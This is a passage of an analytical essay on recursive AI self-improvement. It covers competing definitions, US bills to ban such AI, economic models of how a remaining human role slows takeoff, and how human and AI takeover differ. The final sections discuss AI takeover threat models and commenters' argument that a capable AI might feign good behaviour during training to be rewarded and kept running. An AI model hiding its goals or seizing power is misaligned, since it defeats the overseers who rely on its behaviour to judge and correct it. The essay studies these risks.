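Chen and colleagues draw the line in almost the opposite place in their survey of research on self-improving AI. Their scale of loop closure depends on who validates an improvement, and they count a loop as closed only when no person reviews the changes. A laboratory where AI designed every model and people checked each one could count as fully recursive by Anthropic's standard and still have a human in the loop by Chen and colleagues' standard.

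The survey also separates bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In the bounded kind, a system improves against a fixed external standard, such as how fast a program runs while still passing the same tests. In the open-ended kind, the system can also change the standard or the method of improvement. For example, it might replace speed with a different goal. Almost all the research in the survey is bounded.

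So far, AI has been weak at judging its own work. The survey ranks ways of checking an improvement, from formal proof checkers (strongest) to a model's unaided opinion of its own output (weakest), and finds that stronger checks go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement. Models often cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying can make their answers worse. In one study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, revision mostly improved fluency and style. It did much less for accuracy, and it pulled the text towards what the revising model would have written anyway. Many researchers have therefore gone back from self-critique to external checks. The systems that improve most reliably depend on something outside themselves, at least for the standard of what counts as better.

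A good external check does not remove the need to choose a goal. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scale leaves out the choice of goal. A laboratory could therefore be rated as having a closed loop even though people still chose every question.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta, reject closed-loop self-improvement as a goal. They list seven things that AI researchers mean by "self-improvement". The first is ordinary training, in which a program adjusts its own weights to fit data, so in that sense AI has been improving itself for decades. Next come models that train on their own outputs, set themselves tasks, grade themselves or change their own code. The last is "metaphorical or rhetorical usage", which they associate with industry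 and the media. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense, where a system can change its weights, training data, objective, architecture and code to design more capable versions of itself, was still theoretical when they wrote.

They propose "co-improvement" as a better goal. People build the first system and then keep doing research with it, so that both get better at research. They want developers to train and test AI specifically for collaboration, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this to be both safer and faster than trying to remove people from the research, because people would have more chances to steer and because people and AI are currently good at different things.

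The argument about speed holds only for a limited time. Experiments on mixed teams suggest that people add most where they are better than the AI, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. They also expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, yet they want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. Once such a system exists, its improvement would no longer depend on human ability. People would be necessary only if laws, companies or the design of the AI gave them a role, as a judge's signature is necessary for a warrant. Co-improvement would then protect human control, but it would not guarantee that people contribute to the improvement itself.

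The definitions give different verdicts on the laboratory of 100 researchers and several thousand agents, in which the researchers choose the questions and accept or reject the results:

| Definition | What it requires | Does the laboratory meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive improvement in *From AGI to ASI* | AI helps with AI research | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement for Anthropic | AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | No, people choose the questions |
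| Open-ended self-improvement for Chen and colleagues | A closed loop that can also change its own standards | No, people accept or reject the results |
| Co-improvement for Weston and Foerster | People and AI do the research together, and both get better | Only if the researchers also get better |

### Bills against self-improving AI

A law that bans self-improving AI has to settle on one definition, although researchers can work with several. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that violations could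 bring up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

Casar presented the bill as a measure against recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves "without human input". In the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar describes the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans". Both descriptions suggest that human involvement affects whether AI development counts as recursive self-improvement.

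Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill. The bill would instead ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, own, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including for use inside a company.

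This wording depends on what a system can do, with no exception for systems that people supervise. A laboratory whose agents could automate AI research would break the law even if a researcher had to approve every step, and might break it even if the laboratory never used them for research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a system's ability to modify its own functions is another of the traits. That could cover many existing agents, since they already edit the notes, instructions and tools that guide their later work.

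Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The objection seems fair given the bill's wording. The bill sets no minimum amount of automation, and its sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It is debatable whether a doubling of Anthropic's pace would count as "greatly" accelerating research. The objection may not trouble the sponsors much, since they want to pause advanced AI development anyway.

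Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, announced plans in the same month for a separate Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the act would ban recursive self-improvement. It would also ban models from changing "on their own" their main goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would apply until the government had safeguards in place and an agency gave approval. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* again uses the phrase "without human input".

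Khanna explained the term on television as AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" but can train itself, and said nobody could build it yet, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. Days earlier, a press release from Sanders and Casar had said that models could already automate the research that produces smarter AI. The three politicians are allies who want to ban the same thing, but Khanna treats it as a future technology, while Sanders and Casar describe part of it as already here. They may still agree about what current models can do, because Khanna seems to have meant a loop without people, while the press release described the work AI does in a loop that still includes them.

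### Would a nominal human step be enough?

Suppose agents at a company design and train each new model, and a manager signs the approval for it without reading anything. In another company, researchers choose the direction, read the results and often reject them, while similar agents do the rest. The wordings would probably treat the two companies as follows:

| Wording | Does it cover the company with the unread signature? | Does it cover the company with active researchers? |
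|---|---|---|
| AI that improves itself "without human input" | Arguably not, since a signature is an input | No |
| AI that "isn't being trained anymore by human beings" | Unclear, especially if an employee starts each training run | Probably not |
| AI with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research | Yes | Yes, if the agents are capable enough |

A ban that applied only when humans had no input would be easy to escape. A company could hire someone to press a button without changing the speed of progress or anyone's ability to stop it. The Sanders and Casar wording closes this loophole, but it also treats both companies alike. It would give a company no reason to keep its researchers involved, because their involvement would not make its agents legal.

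The choice of wording could affect what Congress does next. Reason reports that Casar called in November for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract Republican support. A bill that used the phrase "without human input" from the press coverage would have the same loophole, while one that kept the language about capacity might still apply broadly despite being shorter.

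Under Khanna's plan, the new agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside the laboratories. A company that avoided the ban by having a manager sign something nobody had read would still need a licence, and the auditors might notice.

American lawmakers have met the same difficulty in bills about AI in the workplace. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age* finds that some bills forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI for decisions, some require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, and others ask for "meaningful review". The manager who approves designs without reading them satisfies a rule against relying solely on AI, at least on paper, and she is also the final decision-maker. She would fail a requirement of meaningful review if an inspector tested her with a deliberately flawed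 design.

A law could also limit the speed of progress, whatever role people play in it. Suppose it banned AI that made a laboratory progress more than twice as fast as before. METR's estimate for Anthropic was slightly below that limit, but its range of uncertainty extended well above it. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not have determined whether the company had broken such a law.

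Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan propose to start by measuring how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research and development on their own. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes their bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would track this. The phrase "on their own" creates less of a loophole here, because the manager's signature could not change the result of a test of what a system can do alone.

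## How a remaining human role limits the speed of takeoff

Even a reliable test of what AI can do on its own would not show how fast a laboratory will progress while people still do part of the work. A small human role can hold back everything else or make almost no difference. To tell which, a forecaster has to know what the people do, how long they take and whether anything could replace them.

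### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law for the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction f of the work runs s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI then does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days and people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9 times as fast as before. If AI does 99 days' worth, the project takes 1.99 days, which is about 50 times as fast. Making the AI faster helps much less. If it still did only 90 days' worth, an AI that worked 1,000 times as fast as people would raise the project's speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9, and one that worked instantly would raise it to 10.

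Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its engineers merged more code, human code review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas for projects than the company can pursue. Checking the AI's work can also add to the human part. If it added 5 days to the project, the project would take 15.9 days, and the speed-up would fall from 9 times to about 6. But people also work to remove bottlenecks, and *From AGI to ASI* predicts that tasks that still need people will come under growing pressure to be automated.

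Amdahl's law gives the speed of the work at one moment. A laboratory that runs nine times as fast this year might slow down later as good ideas become harder to find, or it might keep speeding up because its results improve the AI that does the research.

### When progress feeds on itself

Most attempts to tell these cases apart use a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, for example how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant:

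growth rate of A = A^(−b) × L^m

Here b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and m measures how much extra labour helps. If researchers duplicate each other's work, m is below 1. If b = 0.6, m = 0.9 and labour stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a third, because 2^(−0.6) is 0.66. AI progress has not slowed like this, partly because companies kept hiring. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year.

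If AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate then becomes A^(m − b). Growth accelerates if m is larger than b, that is, if r = m / b is above 1. In the example r is 1.5, and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 23 per cent.

In a hybrid laboratory, people and AI both supply labour. If H is the amount of human labour, a simple way to combine them is:

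labour = H^(1−f) × A^f

The fraction f now measures how strongly research depends on AI labour, so 1 per cent more AI labour has the same effect as f per cent more of both human and AI labour. The growth rate becomes H^((1−f)m) × A^(fm − b). If human labour H is fixed, growth accelerates when fm is larger than b, or equivalently when f × r is above 1. If r is 1.5, this happens once f passes two thirds, even if people still contribute to the research.

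| f | Change in the growth rate each time A doubles (b = 0.6, m = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 (people only) | −34% |
| 0.5 | −10% |
| 0.67 | None |
| 0.8 | +9% |
| 0.9 | +16% |
| 1 (AI only) | +23% |

Growth doesn't change abruptly when f reaches two thirds, since growth that slows very gradually looks much like growth that speeds up very gradually. Bostrom's crossover, at half of the contribution, has no special significance in this model either. If r were 4, acceleration would start when f was only a quarter.

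We can't infer f from the share of code that AI writes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each input's effect on research equals its share of spending. A laboratory that spent 30 per cent of its research budget on running AI researchers would have an f of about 0.3, even if AI wrote nearly all its code. No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, but we don't know how much less.

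Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the feedback loop. They multiply three effects: how much better AI increases research effort, how much research improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve AI. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. On their rough figures, this requires research to become 15 per cent more productive with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain while its models rose 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point.

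The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain an acceleration, especially since the staff's estimate is likely too high. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think recent points have been worth more than early ones. Two of them add in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A laboratory can also speed up a great deal without passing the threshold, as Anthropic may have done when its pace nearly doubled. In that case, better AI makes research faster, but not by enough to keep the acceleration going.

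### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is about 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4.

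Others have studied particular fields. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the history of chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, used computer vision and language models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from data on computer vision and adjusts for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter. Tadepalli's estimate relies mainly on how much cheaper models have become to run, because that determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

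| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | f needed for acceleration (1 / r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Impossible even at f = 1 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.93 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.83 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.79 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.53 |

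All but one of these ranges include values below 1, where progress would slow down even without people. The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. Past software gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and some of them work well only at large scale, so r may be lower when the number of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The estimates also depend on rough measures of effort, such as the number of people publishing papers in a field.

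In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's results, which gives m = 1.40 and b = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings have. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

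We can repeat the calculation for hybrids by keeping these numbers, starting at the same pace and lowering f:

| f | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 17 months |
| 0.9 | 13 | About 2 years |
| 0.8 | 30 | Between 4 and 5 years |
| 0.75 | 83 | About 12 years |
| 0.7 | Never | Never |

A modest human share can therefore stretch an explosion from months to years, even when f is above the threshold. It might also prevent the tenfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden guess that, after full automation, software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its limits. At f = 0.75, the speed-up would take 83 doublings, or 25 factors of ten, so software would probably reach its limits first. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly conclude that growth in the wider economy may take many decades to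 become dramatic if it is only just above the threshold.

### Work that only people can do

Unlike Amdahl's law, the formula for hybrid labour sets no limit on how far adding AI labour can increase total research labour. With f at 0.9, a laboratory with 100 times as much AI labour would have 63 times as much research labour in total. Under Amdahl's law, the same f means the laboratory can never go more than 10 times as fast, however much AI labour it adds.

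The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how well AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 if the two are strict complements, meaning that a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions, 1 in the formula for hybrid labour, and higher if AI can easily take a person's place.

If human judgement and AI labour are strict complements, more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if every experiment needs an hour of a researcher's judgement, 100 researchers who work eight hours a day can approve at most 800 experiments a day, whether they have a thousand agents or a million. Better software can't raise that limit while each experiment still needs the hour. Progress can't keep accelerating until experiments need less human judgement, or none, or the supply of human judgement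 grows.

In fact there is a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1. If AI can do a share f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, Tadepalli's model puts the most research that the laboratory can do, compared with people alone, at:

ceiling = (1 − f)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 for strict complements but about 370 when σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. If AI can do 99 per cent, the ceilings are 100 and about 134,000. The laboratory gets close to these ceilings only with an enormous amount of AI labour.

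These ceilings assume that f is constant. In Tadepalli's model, f rises as AI improves, although some tasks always remain for people. Growth can still accelerate without end if both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour that the chips can supply more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Both conditions are needed because a fixed AI workforce would be spread more thinly as it took on more tasks, while a growing workforce under a fixed ceiling would eventually be held back by the tasks left to people.

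Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of the work is shrinking by using METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length of the tasks AI can complete at that rate has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously required people. If people now did 10 per cent of the work, they would do 4 per cent after one doubling and 1.6 per cent after two.

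Even after leaving out progress that came from greater computing power, Tadepalli finds that the ceiling doubles 3.45 times for each doubling of past research, while AI labour doubles only 1.07 times. An explosion requires both numbers to be above 1, and they were in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion. In 80 per cent of the simulations, AI labour grew more slowly than the ceiling, so people were not the main obstacle. Treating human and AI tasks as strict complements would lower the ceiling's number to about 1.35, which is still above 1.

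The model's weakest step is probably using time to measure difficulty. It assumes that an AI that can do a task of a given length can also do every shorter task. But a researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a project is hopeless, and this judgement could be one of the last things AI learns to do well. If many human tasks are like this, the human part will shrink more slowly than we would expect from the measurements. The task lengths also come from only 96 tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates 30 per cent of the remaining human work instead of 60.

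Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. An observer who measured progress during the spurt might conclude that an explosion had begun, even though further progress would soon depend entirely on the process that AI couldn't improve.

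### Computing power as the bottleneck

Computing power may be scarcer than people in a laboratory. If a convincing test of a new training method needs 1 per cent of the computing power of the largest training run, a fixed number of chips limits how many tests the laboratory can run each year. Extra researchers, human or artificial, would mostly add to the list of ideas waiting to be tested.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu try to measure whether research labour can make up for a lack of computing power. In their basic model the two are strong substitutes, which would allow software progress to keep accelerating on the same chips. In a second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the two are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0. Better researchers alone may then not be enough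 to sustain the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu say their data are limited.

It is unclear which model is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and similar work, and 10 per cent on final training runs. This shows that laboratories value experiments highly, though they might manage with fewer if intellectual labour became much cheaper.

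A shortage of computing power for training could also slow takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that algorithms for initial training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If the best new ideas help only in ever larger training runs, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gradually stop benefiting from them.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast illustrates how much computing power might matter. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking. Their median guess is that software would at first progress only about 8 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stayed constant. They still think there is about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion that followed would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and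 about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

This forecast assumes no human delays, such as pauses to understand new developments, make them safe or check the legal risks. Suppose AI could make a year's worth of progress in four months, but the company then stopped for two months each time to examine the results. A year's worth would take six months, so progress would be twice as fast as before instead of three times. Removing the pauses would speed up this company a lot, but it would do much less for one that had to spend those two months waiting for chips anyway.

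### How long each round takes

In the standard model, A becomes infinite at a definite date when r is above 1. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is partly because the model treats improvement as continuous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, in which one version helps to produce the next, and each round takes time.

If the first round took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. But if a person needs a week to review every new version, no round can take less than a week, so at most 52 fit into a year and A stays finite however large each improvement is.

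A fixed human delay rules out the infinite case, which hardly anyone expects, but it doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Fifty-two rounds that each doubled A would multiply it by about 4.5 million billion, though software would reach other limits long before then. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when every round takes the same time.

A week of review matters more when the rest of the round is short. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, and adding a week to a three-month run makes the round only about 8 per cent longer. If AI could instead improve an existing model with updates that took an hour, the review would take up nearly all of each round, and dropping it would make rounds 169 times as fast. Laboratories would therefore be most tempted to drop the review when AI was improving fastest. A manager who signs without reading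 takes seconds, so she adds almost no delay in either case.

### If the people are enhanced

All these calculations hold human labour fixed, but drugs, implants or better training might make people more productive. With f at 0.5 and m at 0.9, doubling every researcher's productivity would make software progress about 37 per cent faster. A one-off improvement like this would not change whether progress accelerates afterwards, because human labour would be fixed again at a higher level.

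The result changes if people keep improving along with the AI. Suppose that whenever A grows by 1 per cent, human labour grows by h per cent. The condition for acceleration then becomes:

r × (f + (1 − f) × h) > 1

With r at 1.5 and f at 0.5, AI labour alone is not enough to make growth accelerate, but growth does accelerate if h is above one third. If human and AI work are strict complements, research can grow only as fast as the slower of the two, so growth accelerates only if h is above two thirds.

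People seem unlikely to keep up even at a third of the pace. Chan and colleagues speculate that AI could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster, which current interfaces do not do. Hiring also increases human labour, but a company whose staff kept growing 2.3-fold a year would have 64 times as many people after five years, and they would need the right skills.

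If people had moved into machines, as in Chalmers's example of gradual replacement, and better software let the laboratory run more of them or run them faster, h could be close to 1. The condition would then be the same as for full automation. The model gives the same prediction whether we call such a laboratory fully human or fully automated.

### Copying the scarce skill

A laboratory can keep copying its AI researchers until it runs out of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a day. At that rate, the chips could do the daily work of 20 million human researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate of tokens per task is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The calculation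 assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

Having many copies of an AI agent helps only if they have the skill that is in short supply. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the laboratory lacks Radford's kind of judgement, 20 million agents without it may not help much, though if one agent acquires it, every copy will have it the same day.

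So the human share of the work is not enough for a forecast. In both of the following laboratories, people do 10 per cent of it:

| Property of the human part | People hold progress back | People hardly slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutability | No experiment can start without a researcher's decision | Agents can make up for a missing decision by running more experiments |
| Copying | Only a dozen people have the necessary judgement | An agent can learn it from past decisions and pass it on to every copy |
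| Speed | A decision takes a week, and everything else takes an hour | A decision takes an hour, and training takes three months |
| Growth of the scarce part | A new researcher needs years of training | The scarce part is computing power, and the company is buying more |

These four properties, together with r and the supply of chips, largely determine how fast a laboratory can progress while people still have a role in its work.

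## Human takeover, AI takeover and mixed cases

Two equally fast takeoffs could leave very different parties in charge, such as an elected government, the head of one company or the AI systems themselves. Forecasters who worry about the outcome usually distinguish AI takeover, human takeover with the help of AI, and a gradual loss of human influence in which nobody seizes power. Telling these apart requires knowing whether a person or an AI is in control, which can be as unclear for a country as for a laboratory.

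### Three ways for people to lose power

The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "AI takeover" for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. People could lose power in several senses. Under domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer feed themselves, form relationships or otherwise build good lives. Under disenfranchisement, humans no longer influence how civilisation develops. One can happen without the others. For example, people might live well for centuries under AI systems but have no say in how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and calls the case for expecting such AI speculative.

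In an AI-enabled human takeover, one person or a small group uses AI to seize power over everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. A ruler with obedient AI systems for police and soldiers would not have this problem. Yet such a takeover would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, because a single dictator's whims still count as human influence.

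In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper. Those that hold back lose out to those that don't, so this can happen without a coup or an AI that wants power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens, much as governments with large oil revenues do now. People could stay rich while their share of influence shrinks, which is relative disempowerment, or struggle to meet basic needs in a fast-growing economy, which is absolute disempowerment.

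Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider disempowerment permanent only if people have handed decisions to AI and have no realistic way to regain their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would lose that much influence without resisting. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the problem and leave out the resistance and conflict that new technologies tend to provoke. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that resistance is likely, and the bills in Congress against self-improving AI are an early example. It is less clear that resistance would succeed, since the broadest of those bills was unlikely to pass.

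### A ruler and his AI

Suppose a man has used AI to seize a country, and AI systems now run its ministries and police. He wants the country to stop importing food. His part in achieving this could range from directing the AI systems closely to just signing off on their plans.

At one end, he studies the plans the AI systems propose, understands what each would do to farmers and prices, and picks one. By the control criterion, this is his government, at least if the AI systems aren't hiding options he would prefer. The contribution criterion gives no definite answer, because neither he nor the AI systems could have done it alone. By the identity criterion, a personal assistant might be part of him, but the systems that run the ministries are not.

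Now suppose he sets the same goal and lets the AI choose the means. The AI moves 200,000 people out of a river valley to make room for wheat, and he learns of it afterwards from the annual report. He still controls whether the country grows its own food. Whether he controls the evacuation depends on whether the AI would have chosen differently if he had cared about the valley. By the contribution criterion, the goal is his and the evacuation is largely the AI's doing. The people who lost their homes have more reason to care about the means than the goal, so saying that he is in charge omits much of what matters to them.

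The hardest case is a ruler whose goals have come from AI advice. He took power to end food imports, but after three years of daily conversations with an AI adviser, he sincerely wants to close the borders altogether. He gives the orders, and the AI obeys them. He is in control this week, but the AI may be in control over the three years as a whole, especially if it could just as easily have led him to want open borders. The contribution criterion attributes the new goal mostly to the AI. The identity criterion could attribute it to him, if he relies on the adviser so heavily that it is part of his mind.

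Human ministers have always influenced rulers too, so influence alone can't make this an AI takeover. It matters whether he would still accept the goal if he knew how he had come to hold it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar standard for ordinary users. It counts a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less faithful to their values, but it doesn't count deference alone. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe risk, in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. A ruler who could choose among advisers might therefore prefer one that distorts his judgement, even if no AI is trying to manipulate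 him.

At the other end, the ruler signs whatever the AI puts in front of him. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this in democracies as well, where politicians would officially make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law says. The control criterion now suggests that the AI holds power, unless it would still obey the ruler if he stopped signing and gave an order. In that case, he has kept power that he doesn't use.

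| What the ruler does | Is the AI part of him? (identity) | Who decides? (control) | Who causes most of the result? (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets goals and understands the means | A personal assistant might be | The ruler | No definite answer |
| Sets goals and lets AI choose the means | Unlikely, since he never sees its reasoning | The ruler for the goal, often the AI for the means | The ruler for the goal, the AI for the details |
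| Has goals that AI advice has shaped | The adviser might be | The ruler this week, perhaps the AI over several years | Mostly the AI |
| Only signs | No | The AI, unless it would obey a new order | The AI |

Forecasts often treat human and AI takeover as separate events. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the team behind the AI 2027 scenarios, gives a guess of between 2 and 20 per cent for the chance that a company head uses AI to become dictator, if the world avoids AI takeover. To check such a forecast, someone would have to decide whether a dictator with an influential AI adviser counts as a human takeover or as one of the AI takeovers that the forecast excludes. The same problem arises if AI systems help a man into power because foreign governments will negotiate only with a human. He would believe that he had taken over, but the systems would plan to ignore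 him once they no longer needed a human negotiator. Asking what would happen if he and the AI disagreed, now and in five years, would tell us more than calling the case a human or an AI takeover.

### Which takeover would be worse

In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a takeover by people would be worse than one by AI, whereas most discussion of AI risk assumes the reverse. He first argues that future AI systems can be expected to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while AI companies try to reward their systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them far more closely than anyone monitors a growing child.

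But a person or AI that seizes the world isn't a random one. We know roughly how much human values vary and much less about what future AI systems will value, so our estimates for AI should be more spread out. This can reverse the comparison. Suppose we score values out of 100 and expect people to average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems to average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below 40 seize power, the people who do so average about 35 and the AI systems about 22.

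Davidson gives a reason to discount this result. Whether an AI seizes power probably depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects laws and accepts correction. A takeover would show that its makers had failed to teach it restraint, but its goals might still be fairly decent. The people most willing to seize the world are likely to be unusually ruthless or self-obsessed. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks is less likely for AI. But a dictator with nothing left to fear might behave better than he did while gaining power.

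Davidson also puts great weight on competence, since a human ruler might make enormous mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid. He grants that a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too. But the more a ruler depends on advice, the more the outcome depends on the adviser's values, so AI advice helps most in the cases that are least clearly human takeovers.

Davidson's main doubt about his own argument is that future systems may learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, such as writing software, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI that took over with drives formed by this training might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people.

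Several LessWrong commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that the comparison depends on how hard it is to give AI good goals. They reasoned that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards and keeps it running. We might then learn almost nothing from its record about what it would do with absolute power, and Davidson's bell curves would have the wrong average as well as the wrong spread.

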